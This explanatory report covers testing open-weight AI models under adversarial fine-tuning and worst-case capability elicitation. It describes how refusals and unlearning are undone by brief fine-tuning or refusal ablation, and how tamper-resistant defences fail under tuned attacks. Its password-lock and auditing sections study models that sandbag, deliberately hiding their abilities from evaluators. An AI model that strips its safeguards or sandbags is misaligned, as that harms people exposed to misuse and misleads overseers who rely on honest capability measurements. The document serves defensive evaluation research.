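# Evaluating open-weight AI models under adversarial fine-tuning and worst-case capability elicitation

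## Why does testing a model as released understate the risk of releasing its weights?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, and a large language model has billions of them. During training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights step by step until the model's predictions improve. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to make models helpful and to make them refuse dangerous requests, and other people use it to adapt a model to a minority language or to legal drafting. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, so users can reach them only through an interface that the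 company controls. People often call open-weight models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that most of their developers keep the training code and data private.

Before releasing a model, a careful developer tests it for dangerous capabilities, for instance by asking it questions about biological weapons or having it try to break into a simulated computer network. Testing the system roughly as the public will use it makes sense for a closed model, but the public will also use modified versions of an open-weight model, including versions that someone has retrained to cause harm.

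This matters more as open models catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a general capability score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag in hacking skills seems to be longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. If those lags persist, a capability that a closed developer now surrounds with filters and monitoring will probably be available to download without those safeguards in well under a year.

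### What a holder of the weights can do

The developer of a hosted model can screen requests and answers, watch for misuse, ban accounts and repair faults. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how each of these controls fails once the weights are public.

A person who runs the model at home can leave out its filters, because they are separate programs. Safeguards inside the weights, such as refusal training, remain after the download, but the user can remove them with further training. According to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a 2025 post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), this takes dozens of training examples and a few minutes. The user also works unobserved, since no company logs the requests.

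Developers also can't withdraw a model from people who have downloaded its weights. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A hosting site can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but this does not remove the copies people already have.

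*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that retraining is a danger for closed models too. Many companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models, and in 2024 Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service to break the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The objection is sound, and closed models that customers can fine-tune need some of the same tests. But a company that sells fine-tuning can still inspect the training data, monitor the resulting model and shut it off.

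### Willingness, suppressed knowledge and ability

Tampering is any change to a model's weights or to its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. Fine-tuning, the best-studied kind, can change three things, and a test of the model as released can miss all of them.

One is the model's willingness to help, meaning simply how often it complies with a harmful request. On a capability test a refusal counts as a failure, so a model that knows the answer and declines to give it gets the same mark as a model that knows nothing. Versions without refusals are easy to find. In a November 2025 talk Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted some 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face under the labels "uncensored" and "abliterated", and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss alone.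 Researchers call the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them the safety gap. It tends to widen as models grow, according to evidence that Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite. If that holds, the test of the released version misleads most for the largest models, where the stakes are also highest. (Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models.)

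Tampering can also restore knowledge that training has suppressed. Some developers and researchers use unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. The model may then do little better than guessing on, say, hazardous biology, and an evaluator who stops there will conclude that it lacks the knowledge, though the knowledge is often still in the weights. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one round of adjustment to the weights. Tse and colleagues cite an arguably more telling result, in which ten training examples unrelated to the hazardous subject were enough. Unrelated examples cannot teach a model the subject, so the knowledge must have been there already.

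Finally, an attacker can train the model on material from the dangerous field and make it more capable than it ever was in the developer's hands. This is possible even when the model has no hidden knowledge to recover. Developers can filter hazardous text out of the training data from the start, and in research by AISI, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford this was more than ten times as effective against adversarial fine-tuning as defences added after training. An attacker then has to teach the model the field from scratch, but it is unclear how difficult that is. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody knows whether obtaining the training data would slow an attacker down. They also cite an experiment in which a model without knowledge of biological threats answered questions about them well when given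 a relevant textbook or paper.

Removing a model's refusals takes little skill, while a real gain in ability may take good data, more computing power and people who know the field. The harder attacks still matter even if few people can carry them out because, as Tse and colleagues observe, a professional team can publish its modified model for ordinary users to download.

### Worst-case capability

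A definition helps to show what an evaluator is trying to find. Let S be a model's score on a test of harmful capability, and let a be a modification, so that a(model) is the modified model. The attacker budget is the compute, data, skill and time that the evaluator assumes an attacker to have. Worst-case capability, W, is then

W = max S(a(model)), over all modifications a within the attacker budget.

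W is the highest score among all the versions of the model that such an attacker could produce. These include the unmodified model, so W is never lower than the score of the model as released.

No evaluator can carry this out in full. The range of possible modifications is practically endless, since even an ordinary fine-tuning attack varies in its data, its training algorithm, the number of steps and the size of each step. Suppose the evaluator tries n attacks, a₁ to aₙ, and calls the best result L:

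L = max { S(a₁(model)), …, S(aₙ(model)) } ≤ W.

L cannot exceed W because L is the highest score among the n attacks, and W is the highest score over a set of modifications that includes them. Another attack can raise L but cannot lower it. L equals W only if the evaluator has tried one of the best attacks, and the evaluator cannot tell from the scores whether this has happened. If ten more attacks fail to raise L, there is some reason to think it is close to W, but the ten may be similar to one another, and an attacker may try something different.

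In a hypothetical example, a model as released answers 20% of the questions on a harmful-capability test. The score rises to 35% after the evaluator removes the model's refusals, and to 50% after further training on the domain. An attack that nobody has tried would reach 60% within the same budget.

| Version of the model | Score (invented) | Share of the elicitation gap |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 20% | Starting point |
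| Refusals removed | 35% | 15 points, closed by the evaluator |
| Trained further on the domain | 50% | Another 15 points, closed by the evaluator |
| Best attack within the budget, never tried | 60% | 10 points, invisible |

Here W is 60% and L is 50%. The elicitation gap is the difference between W and the measured score, so testing only the released model would leave a gap of 40 points. The two attacks reduce the gap to 10. A real evaluator would have only the first three rows of the table (20%, 35% and 50%) and couldn't calculate the remaining gap without knowing W. The rise from 35% to 50% could come from recovered knowledge, new ability or both. To separate them, the evaluator would need a comparison run, such as training on unrelated text.

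What L can support depends on where the danger line is. If the developer has decided not to release a model that scores 45% or more, a result of 50% settles the matter, and no further attack could reverse it. If the line is at 55%, the same 50% looks reassuring and is wrong. A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous, but it cannot by itself show that a model is safe. (There is a statistical wrinkle. All this concerns true scores, and a measured score on a limited set of questions includes some luck. An evaluator who reports the best of many runs will tend to pick up lucky ones, and should repeat the winning attack on fresh questions.)

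The published literature is inconsistent on this point. Tse and colleagues write that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on worst-case behaviour, while tampering tests provide "tighter upper bounds". That is a mistake for W as defined here, because tampering tests raise the lower bound and don't set an upper one. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning attacks usually got more out of a model than prompts did, which supports the narrower claim that the result of a fine-tuning attack can serve as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve. The result is a much weaker guide to what an unknown fine-tuning attack might achieve.

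Published scores for open models are often weak lower bounds on what the models can do. In 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* placed GLM-5.2, an earlier model in the GLM series, four to seven months behind the closed frontier. AISI said it had probably underestimated the open models' maximum capability slightly, because it had made no specific effort to elicit their best performance.

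### Tampering evaluation as a research problem

The view that open-weight models need testing under attack is now fairly common. The UK's AISI called worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step" in 2025, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats analysis of malicious fine-tuning as a requirement of worst-case risk assessment. There is much less agreement on how to do it well. The fullest statement of the problem is a paper by Casper and colleagues, a group of 22 from universities, AI safety organisations, Hugging Face and AISI. It circulated in late 2025 and appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026.

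They divide the technical work on open-weight safety into five areas that follow a model through its life: choosing the training data, training the model to resist tampering, evaluating it under tampering, releasing it in stages, and tracing its copies and descendants. They list 16 open problems across these areas, including four in tampering evaluation.

Evaluators lack a shared, rigorous way to test how well models withstand tampering. Results depend on the attack's settings, and researchers have not agreed whether to measure the amount of tampering in training steps, tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), compute or effort. Toolkits such as *TamperBench* (2026) gather attacks and measurements in one place, but Casper and colleagues judged that no framework yet covered the full range of threats.

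Most studies modify the model by fine-tuning it. Other changes can also weaken safeguards, including pruning (deleting some of the weights), quantization (storing the weights less precisely) and merging two models into one. Researchers have hardly tested these changes against defences meant to resist tampering.

**How to find effective attacks without trying them all.** A safeguard that holds against several attacks may fail against the next, and each attack takes computing time to run. Researchers don't yet have a general understanding of which attacks an evaluator needs to run. Of the four problems, this one bears most directly on the undetected 10 points in the example. If researchers knew that a small set of attacks reliably came close to the best possible result, they could begin to use L to put an upper bound on W.

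Hugging Face and similar sites host thousands of modified models, with different designs and unclear histories, and the number is growing. Evaluating them all by attacking each one would be very expensive.

Casper and colleagues expect a good future with AI to involve a balance of open and closed models, and they do not treat these risks as a case against open weights. They credit open models with speeding up innovation, spreading access and power, and enabling safety research that outsiders could not do through a company's interface. After DeepSeek released R1, for example, independent researchers could study the inside of a model close to the frontier. Casper and colleagues also say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. Some models might enable serious misuse if released openly, even with safeguards, while others might do more harm if kept closed,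 by obstructing science or concentrating power.

W describes only what one set of weights makes possible, not what attackers can get elsewhere, so it does not resolve that uncertainty. If another downloadable model already reached 58% on the invented test, releasing one with a W of 60% would add little risk. This added risk is the marginal risk of the release. Using it as a standard requires some care. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases, each acceptable compared with the previous release, can add up to a large one.

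## What do attacks on the weights reveal that prompts miss?

Evaluators usually search for hidden capabilities by trying prompts, which can miss knowledge that fine-tuning recovers. Che and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on the same models, after training meant to suppress the models' dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning recovered much of that knowledge, including in models where prompts had found almost none.

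### Unlearning under attack

Che and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion weights, and applied eight unlearning methods to its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight versions at even intervals during each method's training and added one model published by another group, for a total of 65. One method, representation rerouting, trains the model so that hazardous topics send its activations in an unrelated direction. Another, Erasure of Language Memory, trains it to imitate a model that lacks knowledge of the subject. A third, Tamper Attack Resistance, trains it against a simulated attacker who keeps fine-tuning it.

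The measure of harmful knowledge was WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test whose questions stand in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. Guessing earns 25%, and the original Llama scored 70%. A low score could also mean that unlearning had wrecked the model, so the researchers measured general ability as well. They gave half the weight to MT-Bench, which grades long written answers and so shows whether the model is still fluent, and a quarter each to two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and AGIEval. They then calculated an unlearning score, U:

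U = (fall in WMDP-Bio − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio − 25%).

A U of 1 means the hazardous-knowledge score fell to the level of guessing and general ability stayed the same. Representation rerouting cut WMDP-Bio from 70% to 26% and general ability by about one point, so its U was (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96.

The researchers then ran 11 attacks on each model. Five were input-space attacks, which change only the text the model receives. GCG and AutoPrompt search for effective strings using the model's gradients, which show how changing the text would affect the output. BEAST builds strings from words to which the model gives a high probability. PAIR uses a second language model to write and revise prompts, and the fifth attack was a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

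The six tampering attacks change the model itself. Two disturb its activations, one at the input layer and one at a deeper layer, and a third prunes 15% of the weights. The other three fine-tune the model. One is a benign attack that uses ordinary Wikipedia text. The other two use biology text, one training a small set of added weights (LoRA) and the other adjusting all the weights. Every attack had to be universal, using one string or modification for all the questions, so none could succeed by forcing the right letter on a particular question.

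The table gives the WMDP-Bio results for the best version from each method.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
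| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| Random misdirection with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

When tested only with prompts, the model defended with representation rerouting scored 28%, three points above guessing, and an evaluator might reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. After tampering, the same model scored 66%. Only Tamper Attack Resistance held up, but its models could barely write fluent text, so they were of little use.

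Che and colleagues say all their fine-tuning took 16 steps or fewer, although the settings they list include some runs of 25 and 50 steps. The discrepancy matters little because a single step was often enough. One step on 64 examples from the non-hazardous part of the biology data raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Harmless text could hardly have taught the models that much, so unlearning had almost certainly only blocked access to knowledge they still had.

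### What the attacks have in common

Che and colleagues measured how far each of 11 attacks raised each model's score. They then used principal component analysis, which finds a few combined scores that reproduce most of the differences in a table of data. Three combined scores accounted for 89% of the variation. If the attacks exploited unrelated weaknesses, describing a model's resilience would take all 11 numbers. The paper describes resilience as lying on a "low-dimensional" subspace, meaning that one can infer a lot about a model's resistance to some attacks from its resistance to others.

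That is encouraging for evaluators who hope to run a few attacks instead of many. But the 65 models all descend from one Llama model, and most are successive versions from the same eight training runs, so one would expect them to vary in only a few ways. The most important of the three combined scores also separates the two attacks that fine-tune on biology text from all the others, so an evaluator who omits those two loses information that the rest can't supply.

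### Predicting prompts that nobody has tried

Developers of hosted models worry about jailbreaks that don't exist yet. Che and colleagues simulated this by treating the prompt attacks as unknown and testing whether tampering results could predict how well they would work. The best predictors were perturbing the activations at either layer, pruning, and benign fine-tuning. Models that were vulnerable to these attacks also tended to be vulnerable to prompt attacks.

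Adding tampering attacks to known prompt attacks modestly improved predictions of how well the strongest prompt attack would work. When the researchers predicted its success from four other attacks, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.77 using only prompt attacks and 0.83 using a mix of prompt and tampering attacks. (A correlation of 1 would be perfect prediction.) Tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions for the average prompt attack. The prompt attacks already predict each other well because they are so similar, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. A new kind of jailbreak may be less similar to them, in which case tampering results would be more useful than this experiment suggests.

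Fine-tuning on biology text instead gave a cautious estimate of how well prompt attacks would do. The better of the two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK's AISI then supplied a private prompt attack that only its affiliated authors knew. Pruning and benign fine-tuning still predicted this attack's success, though the correlations were weaker, and fine-tuning on biology text matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

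The pattern has exceptions. On the original Llama, where there was nothing to restore, the best prompt reached 75% and the best tampering attack 71%. Che and colleagues also attacked nine off-the-shelf Llama versions, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, and measured how often they complied. Fine-tuning beat the five standard prompt attacks on all but an "uncensored" model that already complied. So fine-tuning seems especially good at undoing suppression, and may have less of an advantage where there is none. Fine-tuning also didn't generally beat Cascade, a private attack by the company Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation.

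These results all come from one small model, and the unlearning results come from multiple-choice questions in one field. Recognising the right answer about a pathogen is much easier than helping someone through months of laboratory work. When Che and colleagues tried another biology test, from AISI, tampering success on WMDP-Bio only weakly predicted the results. A tampering result may help predict how well other attacks do on the same test, but be much less useful for predicting performance on other dangerous tasks.

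### What a tampering score bounds

Let P be the highest score that any prompt could draw from a hosted model, and T the best score an evaluator gets by fine-tuning it. W is still the worst-case capability within an attacker's budget. If the evaluator's fine-tuning falls within that budget, then

P ≲ T ≤ W.

The first sign is a tendency seen in experiments, and Cascade shows that it does not always hold. The second sign follows from the definition of W.

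T is a sensible cautious figure for a company that keeps its weights private, because if a model still can't do something dangerous after fine-tuning, a user who can only prompt it probably won't get it to do so either. For an open-weight model, T is a lower bound on what an attacker could elicit, since the attacker can repeat the evaluator's fine-tuning, run it for longer, use better data, or prompt the retrained model more skilfully. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that a practical defence can at most make this onerous.

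Like the risk framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI, the forum post *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* uses the language of upper bounds. It asks whether fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs "upper-bounds the model's capabilities" when a model deliberately underperforms on tests, and argues that current models would find it hard to resist such training. That may well be right, but what a model can hide from its developer is a separate problem from what an outsider could do with new data and a larger budget.

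If developers have defended a model specifically against fine-tuning, an attacker could get a lower score by fine-tuning it than by prompting it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* describes tests on three open-weight models, including ones with safeguards designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. Those safeguards remained brittle when the attacker left the weights alone and used a malicious system prompt, supplied the opening words of the answer, or changed the internal activations.

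In an April 2025 talk, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) made much the same distinction between closed and open-weight releases. He argued that resistance to fine-tuning on a few examples could be the basis of a safety case for a closed model. For an open-weight model, he argued only that such resistance could support a case that the release is probably no worse than the alternatives people already have.

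### The safety gap and model size

Unlearning is only one safeguard, and developers of leading open-weight models more often train them to refuse. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured what those refusals hold back in models from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. The group, from the research organisation FAR.AI, defined a model's effective dangerous capability, E, as

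E = compliance × accuracy.

Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers, measured on 283 generated questions about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. Accuracy is the model's score on the WMDP tests. The software reads the probabilities the model gives to options A to D, so a refusal can't lower the score. The safety gap is E without safeguards minus E with them.

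The toolkit removes refusals in two ways. One is fine-tuning, either on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or on harmless examples. The other is refusal ablation, which requires no training. It finds a direction in the model's activations associated with refusing and changes the weights so that the model can no longer produce activity in that direction. Multiplying the published accuracy and compliance figures gives these values of E for biology in the Llama 3 family:

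| Size (weights) | E as released | E after fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples | E after refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 3 billion | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 405 billion | 0.03 | 0.68 | No usable version |

With fine-tuning, the gap roughly doubles, from 0.32 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that it widens with size, which is broadly right, but it narrows at 70 billion parameters because that model already complied with 18% of the biology requests as released. E after fine-tuning rises steadily with size. Accuracy goes from 57% in the smallest model to 85% in the largest, and removing the refusals barely changes it, so a larger model can give more correct information once it stops refusing.

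The last row shows how much this kind of measurement depends on the attack. After ablation, the largest model appears less dangerous than the 70-billion-parameter model (0.68 against 0.81), even though it is more accurate. This is probably because the researchers could not make a good ablated version of it. If ablation had raised its compliance to 99%, as it did for the 70-billion-parameter model, its E would have been about 0.84.

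Fine-tuning also cut the 8-billion-parameter model's quality score on harmless trivia questions from 93% to 70%, while ablation left it at 92%. An evaluator who uses only fine-tuning could therefore underestimate how useful the model would be with its safeguards removed.

People can also remove safeguards by accident. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 harmless examples raised its compliance with biological weapons requests from about zero to 86%, although many of those examples contained explicit refusals.

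E is a rough proxy. It will be too high if models do worse on dangerous questions than on the benign ones used to measure accuracy. It could also be too low, because the toolkit does not train the model in biology, so it measures willingness and leaves out any ability an attacker might add. The study covers two model families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and neither had safeguards built to resist tampering.

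### Knowledge that the developer left out

Filtering the training data ought to be harder to reverse than unlearning or refusal training. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, using a set of tests called BioRiskEval on the seven-billion-weight version of Evo 2. Evo 2 learned from DNA sequences roughly as a language model learns from text. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, from the training data.

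For the first test, the researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses from one genus, leaving out a single species, then checked how well it predicted the missing species' genome. Within 50 steps, or 0.72 hours on one H100 chip, it predicted that genome about as well as harmless DNA from its original training. Leaving out a whole genus made the ability much harder to restore. In one virus family, 1,000 steps lowered the measure of prediction error by about 20%, but it was still worse than for harmless DNA. In another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. Species within a genus have very similar genomes, so an attacker who has data on some of them needs little or none on the others.

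The second test measured how well the model could rank mutations by their effect on a virus. Evo 2's correlation with laboratory results was 0.034 as released and 0.164 after 2,000 fine-tuning steps, which took 28.9 chip-hours. The fine-tuned score is close to that of ESM 2, a protein model trained without such a filter.

Wei and colleagues then tried probing, which leaves the weights unchanged. A probe is a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activations, and it can pick up information that never reaches the output. Probing the released model gave a correlation of 0.159 on mutations, so nearly all of what fine-tuning had achieved was available without fine-tuning. In the third test, a probe fitted to 37 influenza strains predicted how lethal 332 others were in mice, with a correlation of 0.46 in the best layer.

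The probe itself accounts for some of that performance. As a control, the researchers fitted the same kind of probe to a Llama language model not trained specifically on DNA sequences. Evo 2 did 53% better on mutations and 77% better on lethality, which puts Llama at roughly 0.10 and 0.26. The difference between the models better measures what Evo 2 had learned despite the filter, and it is much smaller than Evo 2's own scores. The lethality data also cover only one kind of virus. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, call the model's predictions too modest and unreliable to be easily weaponised today.

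Filtering held up much better in the language models of *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the study by AISI, EleutherAI and Oxford. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that undoing it there can take up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Steps in different models aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between 50 and 10,000 is large enough that evaluators shouldn't assume a filter that works for text will work for genomes. The protein study puts the cost of one full adversarial fine-tuning run on its own models at about $50, so an attacker could afford many attempts.

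## How can an evaluator tell whether the attack was strong enough?

When every attack on a model fails, either the model lacks the capability or the attacks were too weak, and the scores look the same in both cases. Evaluators can check the attacks by trying them on a model with a skill that researchers have deliberately hidden. The researchers know how well that model can perform, so they can measure how much of that performance each attack recovers.

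### Skills hidden on purpose

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Anyone testing the model without the password would conclude that it was bad at programming or mathematics. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden skill without using the password.

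Fine-tuning on good demonstrations (questions with high-quality answers) worked very well. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, performance often stayed far below the password score, however many the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that this result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test.

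They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. The model attempts each problem, and training rewards correct answers. This recovered most of the performance in coding but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they concealed their true ability during evaluation. The team also gave some of the models distracting habits, such as switching languages. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations to find the sandbaggers, but classified only one of the five models correctly. Prompting did not reliably restore the two sandbagging models' full performance, but fine-tuning them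 on one correct demonstration from the test did.

The demonstration helped only if it came from a task on which the models were sandbagging. Training the models not to refuse did not help. Greenblatt and colleagues had found something similar. In their work, examples from one locked subject unlocked other locked subjects, but examples from a subject that wasn't locked did little. An evaluator who only removes a model's refusals could therefore miss a skill that a single relevant example would reveal.

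Fine-tuning sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, and the second team still misjudged three of the five. This is a serious problem for catching deceptive models, but it matters much less for estimating worst-case capability, where the evaluator wants the highest score regardless of its cause.

It is unclear how well these results carry over to skills that nobody hid. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) also relies on password-locked models. A deliberately hidden skill may be easier to recover because the model was recently trained in it and the lock is a simple rule. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked later. But a hidden skill may also be harder to recover, because the model was trained to conceal it, whereas a naturally latent skill may need only a better prompt. Taylor and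 colleagues think their sandbagging models may be harder to detect than models that sandbag by accident. They also think password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals.

A method that fails on a password-locked model is clearly too weak. But the test is fairly easy to pass, and it only covers recovering skills the model already has. Evaluators have no equivalent of the password score for abilities that an attacker might add.

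### How a weak attack flatters a safeguard

The same difficulty affects claims about tamper resistance, the amount of modification a safeguard withstands. Let R be the smallest budget with which any attack can bring a model's harmful capability up to the danger line. If a tester's attack gets there with a budget of B, then

R ≤ B,

because some other attack might get there with less. If all the tester's attacks fail within 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, this puts no lower limit on R. It shows only that those particular attacks need more than 5,000 steps.

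*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) showed how much this matters by re-examining representation noising and Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), two of the methods that Che and colleagues also attacked. The developers of representation noising had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) claimed that TAR resisted 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and called it "the first method robust under the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider".

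Qi and colleagues mostly repeated the original attacks with small changes. For representation noising, they shuffled the training examples, which the original code had presented in a fixed order, and ran the attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run produced a model about as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack. They also ran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed and that the third raised the score on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge, to about 45%. In the new runs, the highest score for each attack was above 60%, close to the original model's score.

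Such runs differ only in the random seed, a number that fixes chance details such as the order of the examples. *Representation Noising* (2024) acknowledges in an appendix that its defence survived three passes through the attack data with one seed but failed after one pass with another, at the same training speed. Seeds can also change which of two defences looks better. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), representation noising had a harmfulness score of 16 on the first seed, against 27 for a defence called BECON (lower is safer). On the next two seeds, representation noising scored 44 and 37, while BECON scored 25 both times. An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result, so the fairest comparison is between each defence's worst seed, which gives 44 for representation noising and 27 for BECON.

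The training settings mattered too. TAR seemed to work partly by making the first few steps of fine-tuning so unstable that they damaged the model. When Qi and colleagues made the start of training gentler, the attack succeeded consistently. They found this weakness by working out why the defence had held, which is probably a better use of an evaluator's time than trying settings at random.

The choice of data can also mislead an evaluator, because a defence that withstands fine-tuning on harmful examples may fail when the examples are harmless. Fine-tuning on 100 benign examples largely undid representation noising, and a model protected with TAR regained hazardous knowledge after training on biology text that TAR's developers had never meant it to forget.

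Without any further training, an early version of TAR scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio in the standard test, the same as guessing. That test measures only which of the letters A to D the model prefers. The score rose above 45% when the questions were in the model's usual chat format and people or GPT-4o read its full answers. A later version fixed this, but was overly cautious about harmless biology. TAR's developers had also reported the average result over 28 attacks, although an attacker needs only one that works. Two of the 28 used LoRA and largely broke the defence, but they barely moved the average.

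### Claimed and independently tested resistance

Casper and colleagues find a similar pattern across the field. Papers that propose defences often report that their defences resist adversarial fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers test these defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Che and colleagues undid leading unlearning methods in 16 steps or fewer.

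Some of this gap may arise because one figure counts examples and the other counts steps. A step usually processes many examples at once, and several of the attacks on TAR used 64. At that rate, 10,000 examples take only about 156 steps, no more than the outside testers report. *TamperBench* cites the same comparison but gives both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger than Casper and colleagues' wording supports. But units can't explain the gap for TAR, which was claimed to withstand 5,000 steps and which Qi and colleagues broke with runs of 1,000 steps.

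### TamperBench

If a safeguard's apparent strength depends so much on the attack's settings, an evaluator should search for effective settings, using the same method for every model. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, FAR.AI and other institutions built a toolkit for this, TamperBench, and used it on 21 models with up to eight billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added defences.

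Each model underwent nine attacks. Two fine-tuned it on harmless data, to imitate a user who weakens the safeguards by accident. Six fine-tuned it on harmful data, including three forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which combines harmful fine-tuning with techniques from jailbreak prompts. The last attack disturbed the model's internal activations without changing its weights.

A search program ran 40 trials with different settings for each pairing of a model and an attack. This took 7,560 trials in total, which helps explain why evaluators rarely do it.

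The researchers scored each trial for harm and usefulness. The harm score, from a test called StrongREJECT, runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complies with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers are. They measured usefulness with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They discarded any trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score, and reported the highest harm score among the rest.

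The usefulness condition matters because an attack can badly damage the model's abilities. When the researchers looked only for the highest harm score, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies with every request but probably can't help much with any of them. The 10% limit is a judgement, and allowing a 20% loss raised the harm scores further. An attacker who needs the model for only one narrow task might accept an even larger loss of general ability.

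All 21 models reached a harm score above 0.74 under at least one attack. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of them, so an evaluator who ran only that attack would have underestimated how harmful the other seven could become. The underestimate would often have been small, because that attack averaged 0.84 and ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82. In smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, the scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.93.

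The defences gave little protection. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. The researchers also applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

They then tried a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and harmful material in 2% of the data. After they tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, Qwen3-8B's harm score was 0.07, compared with at least 0.82 under the full-strength attack. Reporting only the first score would be accurate but very misleading.

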